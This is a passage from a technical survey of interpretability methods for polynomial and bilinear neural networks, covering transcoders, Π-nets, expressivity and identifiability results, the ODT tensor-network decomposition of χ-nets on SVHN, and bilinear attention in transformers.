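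The connections looked mostly linear. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature's strength by 1, the Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Ordinary MLPs could still compute many products of different features, because the test changes only one feature at a time. The function z₁z₂ would pass, since lowering z₁ by 1 lowers the output by exactly z₂, as the Jacobian predicts. In a bilinear layer, only a feature's interaction with itself would make the prediction inexact.

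As a control, Farnik and colleagues randomly reset a language model's weights and found that the Jacobians were much less sparse than in the trained model. Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the negation circuit with those of a random matrix, but they don't report a similar control for the correlations across all features. Farnik and colleagues' method handles only ordinary MLPs so far, but they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to gated linear units, which most recent language models use.

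### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replace MLPs with transcoders, wide layers of sparse ReLU features, to separate the part of a connection that depends on the input from the part that doesn't. An earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number. That number is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

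These fixed connections don't show an AND as directly as the bilinear layer's table T, which has a separate entry for it. Suppose s and n are 1 when sentiment and negation are present and 0 otherwise. The transcoder feature ReLU(s + n − 1) is active only when both are present, while ReLU(s + n) is active when either is. Both have the same weights on s and n, so a reader also has to consider the bias and the typical strengths of the inputs.

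Transcoders have the practical advantage of working on existing models, but their main weakness is that they may reproduce the MLP's output by a different method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple model that computes the absolute value of each input. Olah trained transcoders on data in which one input made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this input and produced its answer, although the original model processed it like any other. The feature made the transcoder's activations sparser, which training rewarded. Requiring the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian largely removed the problem, though Olah describes these results as very preliminary.

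*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. In a toy model of logical operations, these transcoders replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that together behaved the same way.

Olah distinguishes modelling what activations represent from modelling how a network computes them. A poor description of the representation may be hard to use, but a false model of the computation can predict the wrong behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. With a bilinear layer, SAEs are needed only for the representation, because the weights specify the computation. A badly chosen dictionary can still hide a simple circuit, as the training-time experiment showed, but it can't change the function the layer computes.

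### Products inside the autoencoder

*PolySAE* (2026) keeps the SAE's usual linear encoder but adds products of features to the decoder. Its motivating example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for this compound because it can't represent it as a combination of "star" and "coffee" distinct from the two merely occurring together. Bilinear autoencoders use products of the input's coordinates, whereas *PolySAE* uses products of the SAE's learned features. Its interaction weights describe how features combine within one activation vector, while T describes how an MLP uses one set of features to compute another.

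## Polynomial networks from sigma-pi units to Π-nets

Researchers trained networks on products of inputs decades before anyone tried to interpret their weights. Most wanted better predictions, and later theorists studied which functions a polynomial network can represent. This work explains why polynomial networks store their coefficients as factors, and when a single factor has a definite meaning.

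### Early networks that multiplied their inputs

Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Π-nets*, trace learnable polynomial features back to the group method of data handling, which Alexey Ivakhnenko described in 1971. His method builds a network from quadratic functions of two variables:

y = a₀ + a₁xᵢ + a₂xⱼ + a₃xᵢ² + a₄xⱼ² + a₅xᵢxⱼ

It fits the six coefficients for many pairs of inputs, keeps the functions that predict best on separate data, and uses their outputs as inputs to the next layer. The degree can double at every layer, yet no unit has more than six coefficients. However, each unit uses only two inputs, and Chrysos and colleagues argue that this prevents the method from scaling to large inputs with complex correlations.

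In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland described sigma-pi units, which add up weighted products of inputs:

y = Σⱼ wⱼ Πᵢ∈Sⱼ xᵢ

Each Sⱼ is a set of inputs to multiply together. In the product x₁x₂, for example, x₂ has no effect when x₁ is zero, so one input can act as a gate for another.

The higher-order networks of Lee Giles and Tom Maxwell (1987) can include every product up to a chosen degree:

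y = σ(w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …)

Here σ is a threshold or a similar function. Giles and Maxwell reduced the number of weights by building in symmetries. For instance, if the position of a pattern in a row of inputs should not matter, wᵢⱼ needs to depend only on the distance between i and j. For 512 inputs, this replaces 131,328 quadratic coefficients with 512. But the method only works when the designer knows a symmetry in advance.

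Yoan Shin and Joydeep Ghosh took a different approach in 1991. Their pi-sigma network learns n weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

y = σ(Πₖ (wₖ·x + bₖ)), with k running from 1 to n

A pi-sigma product of n linear functions takes only n(d + 1) weights for d inputs, but a single product can represent few polynomials. For example, it can't represent x₁² + x₂², because a product of two linear functions is zero along a line and x₁² + x₂² is zero only at the origin, so later versions summed several products. A hidden unit in a bilinear layer is a pi-sigma product with n = 2 and no σ, and the layer sums many of them.

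### Counting the coefficients

A monomial is a product of inputs such as x₁²x₃, and its degree is the number of factors, here three. The number of different monomials of degree n in d inputs is

(d + n − 1)! / (n!(d − 1)!)

A network with a separate weight for each monomial soon becomes impossible to store:

| Degree | Monomials in 512 inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 131,328 |
| 3 | 22,500,864 |
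| 4 | 2,896,986,240 |
| 8 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

Factorising the tensors avoids this growth. In a CP decomposition, each term of degree n is a product of n linear functions and needs n·d numbers, plus its output weights. A cubic layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units has four weight matrices with 4.2 million entries in total. Storing all its cubic coefficients separately would take 11.5 billion numbers.

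In return, the layer can only represent coefficient tensors that are sums of 2,048 such terms. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that other tensors may have no best approximation with a fixed number of terms, and that this affects more than a few exceptional tensors.

### The recursion of a Π-net

Chrysos and colleagues designed Π-nets so that terms of different degrees share their factors. In the simplest version, an input x passes through matrices U₁ to U_N as follows:

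h₁ = U₁x

hₙ = (Uₙx) ⊙ hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁

y = Ph_N + β

To work this out to degree 3, let a = U₁x, b = U₂x and c = U₃x. Then

h₂ = a ⊙ b + a

h₃ = a ⊙ b ⊙ c + a ⊙ b + a ⊙ c + a

The result contains cubic, quadratic and linear terms, but the network stores only three input matrices and P. In *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, a longer version of the paper, Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) derive this recursion by factorising the coefficient tensors of all degrees together.

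We can also write h₃ as a ⊙ (1 + b) ⊙ (1 + c), so each hidden unit is a pi-sigma product with biases of 0, 1 and 1. If the recursion stops at degree 2, the output is P((U₁x) ⊙ (1 + U₂x)) + β. This is a bilinear layer with a bias of 1 in one branch, as Sharkey proposed three years later for a different purpose.

A second version of the Π-net mixes the hidden units with a matrix Sₙ before each multiplication:

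hₙ = (Aₙx) ⊙ (Sₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ)

A third version adds a skip connection from hₙ₋₁. The image generator StyleGAN already multiplied its features by linear functions of a transformed noise vector. Chrysos and colleagues believe these multiplications explain why it improved on its predecessor.

### Experiments with Π-nets

The clearest test of the products came from image classifiers without activation functions. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, classified 94.5% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing its activation functions lowered accuracy to 39.1%. Chrysos and colleagues added a product to each block of this reduced network, changing the block's output from z + Cz to z + Cz + (Cz) ⊙ z. This restored accuracy to nearly the original level without activation functions. Blocks of higher degree did worse, possibly because of overfitting. Eight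 blocks of degree 3 already give a polynomial of degree 3⁸, or 6,561.

Activation functions also made little difference when Chrysos and colleagues trained networks to compress and rebuild three-dimensional shapes. The average error was 0.635 mm for the original network, 0.476 mm for a Π-net with activation functions and 0.474 mm for one without.

In their other main experiments, Chrysos and colleagues added products to existing networks and kept the activation functions.

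| Task | Original network | With products |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 95.1% accuracy, 21.3 million weights | 95.1%, 13.2 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% accuracy, 11.2 million weights | 94.5%, 6.0 million |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 76.9% accuracy, 21.3 million weights | 76.9%, 14.7 million |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 23.57% error | 22.88% error |
| Generating CIFAR-10 images | FID 19.06 | FID 16.79 |
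| Generating faces | FID 7.15 | FID 6.82 |

FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The products let several classifiers match the original with fewer weights. On ImageNet, Chrysos and colleagues reported an "extremely small increase" in computation and model size, but by their own figures the model grew by 37% and processed about 12% fewer images per second.

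These 2020 results are weak evidence about pure polynomials. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that Π-nets performed best with activation functions, which make the output only piecewise polynomial. The ImageNet model also passed its quadratic terms through a hyperbolic tangent to keep training stable. Such a network has no single set of polynomial coefficients to analyse. In the longer paper, Chrysos and colleagues report that networks without activation functions seemed prone to overfitting, and that high-degree terms can produce unbounded gradients, which makes normalisation important.

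### How depth raises the degree

Each step of the Π-net recursion multiplies the hidden units by a linear function of the original input, which raises the degree by one. A stacked quadratic layer instead multiplies two functions of the previous layer's output, which doubles the degree. If one layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, the next can multiply them to get x₁x₂x₃x₄. After L layers the degree is 2ᴸ, so six layers reach degree 64, while the recursion needs 63 multiplications.

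Without biases or skip connections, every monomial in the output of a stack of L bilinear layers has degree 2ᴸ. Dooms and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input of each layer in their χ-nets so that the output can also include lower-degree terms.

With 512 inputs, a three-layer stack already has about 10¹⁷ possible coefficients for each output, so the methods for a single layer can't simply be applied to the coefficients of a whole stack.

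### Functions that need depth

Nadav Cohen, Or Sharir and Amnon Shashua compared deep and shallow factorisations in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2016). They divided the input into N patches, each represented by a vector pᵢ. Their shallow network computes a CP decomposition, a sum of products with one linear function per patch:

Σ_z a_z Πᵢ (w_zᵢ·pᵢ)

The deep network combines patches in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on up a tree. This corresponds to a hierarchical Tucker decomposition, which splits a large tensor into small ones arranged in a tree.

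Suppose there are 32 patches of two numbers each, and the function to compute is

(p₁·p₂)(p₃·p₄)…(p₃₁·p₃₂)

A deep network needs only 16 dot products, which it multiplies together. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, terms, and no shallow network of this kind can use fewer. This follows from the rank of the function's coefficient matrix, whose rows correspond to choices from the odd-numbered patches and whose columns correspond to choices from the even-numbered ones. It is an identity matrix of rank 65,536, and each term of the shallow network contributes a matrix of rank one, so the network needs at least 65,536 terms.

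Cohen and colleagues proved that such gaps are typical. Apart from a negligible set, every function that a deep network of this kind computes at polynomial size requires a shallow network of exponential size, even to approximate it. The theorem concerns what networks can represent and doesn't guarantee that training will find these functions. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) note in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* that networks that raise each hidden unit to a power correspond to a different tensor decomposition, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

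The example suggests that an explanation of a deep network should keep the network's intermediate steps. Someone who expanded the function into a single list of terms would have to read 65,536 of them to find 16 dot products.

### The dimension of a network's functions

Kileel and colleagues study networks that alternate weight matrices with an activation that raises each hidden unit to a power r. They measure what an architecture can express by the dimension of the set of functions it can compute. This is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function.

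For example, a network with two inputs, two squared hidden units and three outputs has 10 weights, but the freedom to rescale each hidden unit removes one dimension per unit and leaves eight. Three quadratic functions of two inputs have nine coefficients in total, so the network can't represent every triple. It can only represent triples in which all three functions are weighted sums of the same two squares.

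The dimension can be smaller still. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eight weights and two rescalings, which suggests a dimension of six. Kileel and colleagues found six for cubic units but five for squared ones. Squared units lose one more dimension because rotating the directions inside a sum of two squares leaves the sum unchanged.

An architecture is "filling" if the set of polynomials it can express has the same dimension as the space of all polynomials of the right degree. Kileel and colleagues proved that one narrow layer can prevent this. With 10 inputs, a sufficiently deep network that has a layer of 18 hidden units cannot be filling, however wide its other layers are.

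They also conjectured that in the smallest filling architectures, the widths rise to a peak and then fall. Dao and Rodriguez (2026), in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, found a counterexample with squared units and widths of 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 and 1. It fills a space of 65 dimensions, but removing one unit from any hidden layer reduces the dimension to 63 or less. They also proved the conjecture for networks with at most three weight matrices.

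Giovanni Marchetti and colleagues named this field neuroalgebraic geometry in 2025. Researchers in the field study how geometric properties of a model's set of functions, such as dimension and singularities, affect what the model can express and how it trains.

### Recovering the weights from the function

The dimension also helps determine whether a network's weights can be recovered from its function. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) calls an architecture globally identifiable if, for almost all weights, the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. The architecture is finitely identifiable if, up to the same changes, only finitely many sets of weights give that function. Unlike most work on polynomial networks, the paper gives interpretability as one of its motivations. If very different weights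 produce the same function, the direction that a hidden unit reads may depend on the training run rather than on the function the network computes.

Spare hidden units are enough to cause this problem. Suppose a network with two squared units computes x₁². The second unit can have an output weight of zero, in which case its input weights can take any values. Alternatively, both units can compute x₁² and split the output weight in any proportion. Usevich and colleagues prove more generally that adding a unit to any hidden layer gives infinitely many ways to represent each function of the smaller network.

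For a network with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs, they show that the following condition is sufficient for global identifiability, provided that there are at least two inputs and two hidden units:

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1)

When it holds, standard tensor algorithms can also recover the weights in polynomial time. With squared units and 512 inputs and outputs, it holds for up to 767 hidden units, the same limit that Kruskal's condition gave for a bilinear layer. Usevich and colleagues point out that stronger theorems can extend this range. But identifiability is impossible above 131,328 hidden units, the number of quadratic monomials in 512 inputs.

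For deep networks, they show that checking each pair of successive weight matrices is enough, sometimes with a reduced number of inputs. For example, if no layer is wider than the one before it and there are at least two outputs, a network with squared units is finitely identifiable. With a single output, their result requires at least cubic units in the last hidden layer, which rules out the rotations that leave a sum of squares unchanged.

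They conjecture that these deep networks are also globally identifiable, but have proved only the finite version. Even global identifiability would allow exceptions for special weights. Their own example is a network with two inputs and the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One version squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference, and squares those. Another version first squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and combines the results to get x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It squares these too, giving the first output directly and the second by subtraction:

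(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)²

A researcher reading the first layer would conclude that one network detects the two inputs separately and that the other detects their sum and difference. Both descriptions of the weights are correct, but the function doesn't imply either one. Random weights would almost never produce such a coincidence, but trained weights aren't random.

These theorems also don't directly cover bilinear layers with separate matrices W and V. Writing each hidden unit as a difference of two squares doesn't close the gap, because for any nonzero number c,

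(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((cw + v/c)·x)² − ¼((cw − v/c)·x)²

The same unit can therefore be written as infinitely many pairs of squares, and the directions inside them have no fixed meaning. The unit's symmetric matrix is the same for every c. It is a separate question whether the whole layer's function determines each unit's matrix or only the weighted sum Q of these matrices.

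## Stacked bilinear layers as tensor networks

The eigendecomposition explains one bilinear layer at a time. A stack of layers is a polynomial with too many coefficients to list, but a tensor network can represent it compactly. Dooms and colleagues used this representation to decompose a three-layer image classifier as a whole.

### Tensor networks and their diagrams

A tensor network expresses one large tensor through several small ones that share indices. To find an entry of the large tensor, we multiply the matching entries of the small ones and sum over every shared index. The simplest case is matrix multiplication, (XY)ᵢₖ = Σⱼ XᵢⱼYⱼₖ, where X and Y share the index j. Tensor networks come from quantum physics, where the state of many interacting particles has too many coefficients to store.

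In a tensor network diagram, each tensor is a box and each of its indices is a wire. A vector has one wire, a matrix has two, and the bilinear tensor B has three. A wire between two boxes is a shared index, or bond, and a wire with a loose end is an index of the large tensor. A bilinear layer is a small tensor network, and its diagram shows the CP decomposition. The boxes for W, V and P each have a wire leading to a common dot, which forces the three indices to be equal.

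In *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) apply tensor networks to ordinary neural networks by reshaping a weight matrix into a tensor with more indices and replacing it with a chain or tree of smaller tensors. They suggest that the new intermediate vectors carried by the bonds inside the layer could help interpretability. But the activation functions between layers usually remain, so each layer is a tensor network but the whole model is not. A stack of bilinear layers has no activation functions between its layers.

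### How a stack unfolds into a tree

A χ-net ("Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network") has an embedding matrix, L bilinear layers and an unembedding matrix. Its layers compute (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) without an output projection P, because the next layer's matrices can absorb P.

A tensor network must be linear in each of its inputs, but a bilinear layer uses the same input twice. No linear map can copy a vector in this way, since doubling x quadruples every product xᵢxⱼ. Dooms and colleagues treat copying as a separate operation and move all of it to the bottom of the network. The top layer then takes two vectors, each from its own copy of the layer below, and those copies take two vectors each as well. With three layers, this gives a tree with the following parts:

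| Part | Copies in the tree |
|---|---|
| Unembedding | 1 |
| Third layer | 1 |
| Second layer | 2 |
| First layer | 4 |
| Embedding | 8 |

All copies of a layer have the same weights. The tree's output is linear in each of its eight input vectors, and it equals the original network's output on x when all eight are x.

The tree represents a global tensor with one output index and eight input indices. For a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels and ten classes, this tensor has about 1.2 × 10²⁵ entries, while the network has fewer than a million weights. We can calculate some of the tensor's properties, such as its norm, without building it, by working through the tree one layer at a time.

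### What a separate analysis of each layer misses

One could also apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to each layer separately. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first layer computes

h₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and h₂ = 10x₁²

and the second computes

y = (h₁ − h₂)² + 0.001h₂²

The first layer's interaction matrices are [ 10  0 ; 0  1 ] and [ 10  0 ; 0  0 ], and the second layer's is [ 1  −1 ; −1  1.001 ].

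An SVD of the first layer finds one output direction with 99.75% of the squared norm, which is close to the average of h₁ and h₂. The other direction seems negligible. But substituting the first layer into the second gives

y = x₂⁴ + 0.1x₁⁴

The second layer subtracts h₂ from h₁, which cancels most of what the first layer computes. If we keep only the first layer's strongest direction, the coefficient of x₂⁴ falls from 1 to less than 0.001.

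Analysing the second layer alone is also misleading. One of its eigenvalues is about 4,000 times smaller than the other, yet it produces nearly all of the term 0.1x₁⁴, because h₁ and h₂ can both be large. To rank the directions between two layers, we need to know how large the values along them are and how the later layers use them.

### The ODT algorithm

Dooms and colleagues solve this problem with an algorithm called ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation). It adapts the hierarchical SVD, an older method for tree-shaped tensor networks. Both methods rely on what physicists call gauge freedom, the freedom to change the coordinates between two layers without changing the network's function.

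Orthogonalisation starts at the input and moves upwards. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and factors this matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Q becomes the new layer, and R moves into both inputs of the next one. In the example, the new outputs are q₁ = x₂² and q₂ = x₁², and

R = [ 1  10 ; 0  10 ]

because h₁ = q₁ + 10q₂ and h₂ = 10q₂. The second layer's interaction matrix becomes

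Rᵀ [ 1  −1 ; −1  1.001 ] R = [ 1  0 ; 0  0.1 ]

so y = q₁² + 0.1q₂². In the full algorithm, the second layer's overall scale of √1.01 would move on to the unembedding. The next step brings it back, so we can leave it in place here.

Diagonalisation starts at the output and moves down. For each connection, it computes a Gram matrix G by multiplying the tree by its mirror image and summing over every index except the one at a single copy of that connection. For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the squared norm of the part of the global tensor that passes through v at that copy. The eigenvectors of G can therefore be ranked by their eigenvalues, which measure their importance to the whole network. The first step makes everything below the connection cancel against its mirror image, so each Gram matrix depends only on the layer above it and that layer's Gram matrix.

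In the example, the Gram matrix between the two layers is

G = [ 1  0 ; 0  0.1 ]² = [ 1  0 ; 0  0.01 ]

The direction q₁ has 99% of the squared norm, although x₂² was the minor part of the first layer's output. The same calculation one connection further down gives 1 for x₂ and 0.01 for x₁. In a larger network, G would rarely be diagonal, and its eigenvectors would mix the original directions.

Truncation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each connection and removes the other directions from the layers on both sides. In the example, keeping one direction at each connection leaves y = x₂⁴.

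### Error and cost

Truncating a connection affects every copy of it in the tree, and a tree with L layers has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 connections. To keep the relative error in the global tensor's Frobenius norm to at most ε, it is enough that the eigenvalues removed at each connection sum to at most ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the total. Dooms and colleagues state this condition with the squared Frobenius norms of the Gram matrices, which sum the squared eigenvalues. This seems to be a slip, since the eigenvalues are already the squares of the singular values.

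In the example, the cuts affect six of the seven connections, and each removes 0.99% of the squared norm. The error is guaranteed to be at most √(6 × 0.0099), or 24%, and is actually 10%. The guarantee gets weaker with depth because the number of connections grows, reaching 2,047 at ten layers. It also covers only the error in the weights, and the resulting error in the output depends on the length of the input. With three layers, the worst-case output error is 256 times as large for an input of length 2 as for an input of length 1.

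For layers of width h, the flattened matrix has h rows and h² columns, and factoring it takes about h⁴ steps. Since all copies of a layer are identical, ODT factors each layer only once, so L layers take O(L·h⁴) steps. Memory is the tighter limit because each layer's full tensor has h³ entries, which is about 17 million for a width of 256 and 69 billion for a width of 4,096.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid the full tensors with a recursion that moves upwards from the input. It starts with G equal to the identity matrix and calculates the next Gram matrix G′ directly from a layer's weights:

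G′ = ½P[(WGWᵀ) ⊙ (VGVᵀ) + (WGVᵀ) ⊙ (VGWᵀ)]Pᵀ

For a single layer, the Gram matrix is PSPᵀ, and its eigenvectors are the output directions found by flattening B. For a stack, the trace of the last Gram matrix is the squared norm of the global tensor. Each step of the recursion uses only ordinary matrix products, so the compute it needs grows with h³ if the hidden width is proportional to h. The recursion is used to compare networks, but ODT's downward pass could use the same factored form.

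The norm of the global tensor can also include weights that have no effect. Suppose the first layer computes x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, and the second computes

(x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) − (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄)

The output is always zero, but the two products occupy different entries of the global tensor because its entries depend on which inputs the first layer paired. ODT would therefore rank the four intermediate values as equally important. Averaging the tensor over all orders of its inputs would fix this, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it would require building the global tensor and would destroy the tree structure.

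### The house-number experiment

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 images of digits from house numbers. They converted the images to greyscale, added noise during training and used layers of width 256. They also trained ReLU networks for comparison.

| Layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
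| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

*Introducing χ-nets* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) claims in its abstract that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy" and uses the slogan "Deep interpretability without compromise". The table contradicts both claims, since χ-nets are less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth, and the three-layer χ-net is slightly less accurate than the one-layer ReLU network. The paper's appendix more cautiously claims near parity. It also reports that ReLU networks benefited from longer training while χ-nets sometimes did not, so the gap could widen. The table gives one figure per network, with no range over repeated runs.

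ODT could remove about 70% of the three-layer network's dimensions without reducing its accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The test loss dipped when about 90% had been removed. Dooms and colleagues don't know why, but suggest the network might consist of a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail might upset the balance between these correlations, whereas removing all of it would help.

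They also calculated an effective number of dimensions at each connection, which is low when a few directions have most of the norm:

| Connection | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to first layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| First to second layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Second to third layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Third layer to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The difference is large, but part of it would appear whatever the network had learned. With ten classes, at most ten directions can affect the output at the last connection, so ODT can always remove 246 of the 256 dimensions there, about 24% of the total over the four connections. An SVD of the third layer alone can't find these removable dimensions because it doesn't include the unembedding.

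The effective dimension is low for the first two connections mostly because a constant 1 is appended to each layer's input. This constant produces linear terms that make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices. Dooms and colleagues report that without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 for all layers, though this can't include the last connection, where the maximum is ten. They believe the value of 14 reflects the number of dimensions in the dataset.

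After ODT, the embedding's most important directions, drawn as images, look like edge detectors and rough digits. The first two layers mostly add up a few of these patterns, while the third combines them more densely. Dooms and colleagues traced the third layer's leading eigenvectors for each class back to the pixels, keeping only the linear terms of the first two layers. The top eigenvector for each class is a recognisable digit, and the second is often its most distinctive stroke. As in the MNIST classifiers, negative eigenvectors usually show a stroke that would change the digit, such as a line closing the top of a 5 to make a 9.

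In one example, the network correctly classified a 3 that looked much like a 9. The feature with the largest positive contribution supported 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to just below the score for 3. Looking at only the top few features would have suggested the wrong answer.

### Whether the task needed three layers

If the first two layers were exactly linear, they would merge into the embedding and leave a one-layer network. They are mostly linear, which suggests that the network makes little use of its depth. The accuracies support this, since one layer reaches 83.8% and the next two add only 1.6 points. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues later reached 83–85% on held-out images with a single bilinear layer of width 128, trained on about 73,000 images.

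On SVHN, a single bilinear layer does nearly as well as three, while linear models reach only 23% accuracy. The task therefore requires multiplying pixels together, but multiplying those products in further layers helps little. The project page for *Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues) describes SVHN as a task that single-layer models can't solve, which is true only of linear models.

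ODT revealed near-linearity from the weights that the layer-wise SVD missed. That near-linearity also made the rest of the analysis easier, because an eigenvector can be traced back to the pixels only when the layers in between are almost linear. The experiment doesn't show that people could read a network whose early layers compute important products. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret for this reason.

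The 90% figure may also overstate how linear the layers are in practice because, like an eigenvalue, it ignores the size of the inputs. If a feature z has strength 10, the term 0.1z² contributes as much as z.

### Compositional interpretability

ODT is used to find a simpler description of a network without changing the function it computes. Gauderis and colleagues developed this idea into compositional interpretability, a framework meant to cover any model. It uses category theory to separate a model's wiring from the functions its parts compute. An interpretation describes each part in human terms, and the descriptions must combine along the wiring into an account of the whole model.

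The framework requires an interpretation to describe each part in enough detail to reconstruct that part's function within a chosen tolerance, which is a stricter standard than matching the model's outputs. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true but not detailed enough. Among the interpretations that meet this standard, the framework ranks the shortest, measured in bits, as best. The total length is the number of bits needed to specify the parts and their wiring, which a computer can calculate, plus the number needed to relate the parts to human concepts, which depends on the person.

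A compressive refinement changes the parts and wiring to reduce the first cost while preserving the function. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 features. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire:

| Description of the classifier | Bits |
|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with an unnecessary link between them | 1,824 |
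| The same parts without the link | 1,744 |

ODT fits the definition of a compressive refinement only if its output takes fewer bits to describe, and reducing the number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that. A layer of width 256 in the SVHN network has 131,584 weights, including biases. If ODT kept 77 directions (30%) at each connection, the layer's full symmetric tensor would have 231,231 entries. The description becomes shorter if most of those entries are close to zero, as they are in the network's first two layers, or if the layer stays in factored form.

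Layer-wise methods such as transcoders replace each MLP separately, so they can't simplify a pattern that spans several layers. Global methods, which only have to match the whole network, can find such patterns, but their parts may no longer correspond to parts of the original. ODT avoids much of this trade-off in a χ-net. It ranks directions by their importance to the whole network, but each new layer is still the old one in different coordinates, with some directions removed.

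By the parsimony criterion, the main theoretical result, a refinement improves an explanation when it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. This follows almost directly from defining the total as the sum of the two. Applying the criterion would require measuring how hard the parts are for people to understand, and Gauderis and colleagues offer no such measurement. They show that compression is guaranteed to help if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret, but whether a given code does so is an empirical question. They did not test any of this on a trained network. They suggest tensor networks as a direction for future work, since computers could efficiently calculate both faithfulness and description length in that setting.

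Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have since applied whole-network calculations to a small language model. They trained a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, and compared 101 checkpoints from its training using only the weights. They acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting that a network has changed than at identifying which parts are responsible, and they propose comparing individual paths through the layers next. Transformers also restrict ODT's changes of coordinates. In a plain stack, each connection can have its own coordinates, but all the layers of a transformer read from and write to the same residual stream, so a rotation chosen for one layer also affects the others.

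## Softmax attention and normalization in bilinear transformers

Replacing a transformer's MLPs with bilinear layers doesn't turn the whole model into a polynomial. Up to three other operations still divide by quantities that depend on the input:

| Operation | What it computes | What each result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Exponentials of the scores, divided by their sum | The scores of every position the token can attend to |
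| RMSNorm or LayerNorm | A vector divided by its root mean square or standard deviation | Every entry of the vector |
| Query-key normalization (in some models) | The same kind of division, applied to each query and key | Every entry of the query or key |

The other parts are linear or quadratic, apart from the final softmax, and an analysis can stop at the logits before it.

### Sharkey's path expansion

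Sharkey extended Elhage and colleagues' framework to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i. Let Aʰᵢⱼ be the weight that attention head h gives to position j, and let Mₕ be the product of the head's output and value matrices. The vector that enters the MLP is

xᵢ = eᵢ + Σₕⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Mₕeⱼ

Substituting this into xᵢᵀQxᵢ gives three kinds of terms:

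- eᵢᵀQeᵢ, which pairs the current token with itself
- 2Aʰᵢⱼ(eᵢᵀQMₕeⱼ), which pairs the current token with a token that head h read
- AʰᵢⱼAᵍᵢₖ(eⱼᵀMₕᵀQM_g eₖ), which pairs two tokens that heads h and g read

All the numbers except the attention weights come only from the model's weights. With 12 heads, 91 matrices contain all of these numbers for one output direction. The skip-trigram search described earlier used terms of the second kind.

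Sharkey treats the attention weights as given. The attention scores are easy to read because each is a dot product between a query and a key, and so a fixed function of two tokens. But the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. A token with score 2 gets a weight of 0.88 if its only competitor has score 0. If a third token also has score 2, the weight falls to 0.47, although the first two scores are unchanged. The expansion therefore explains what the MLP does with the tokens the heads attend to, but only part of what determines the attention weights.

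It also omits normalization, and Sharkey leaves models with more layers as an exercise for the reader. In a deeper model, the attention weights in later layers depend on the outputs of earlier MLPs, so taking those weights as given leaves more of the computation unexplained.

### Bilinear attention

In bilinear attention, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it, each head has two sets of query and key matrices. Its attention weight is the product of the two scores:

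aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

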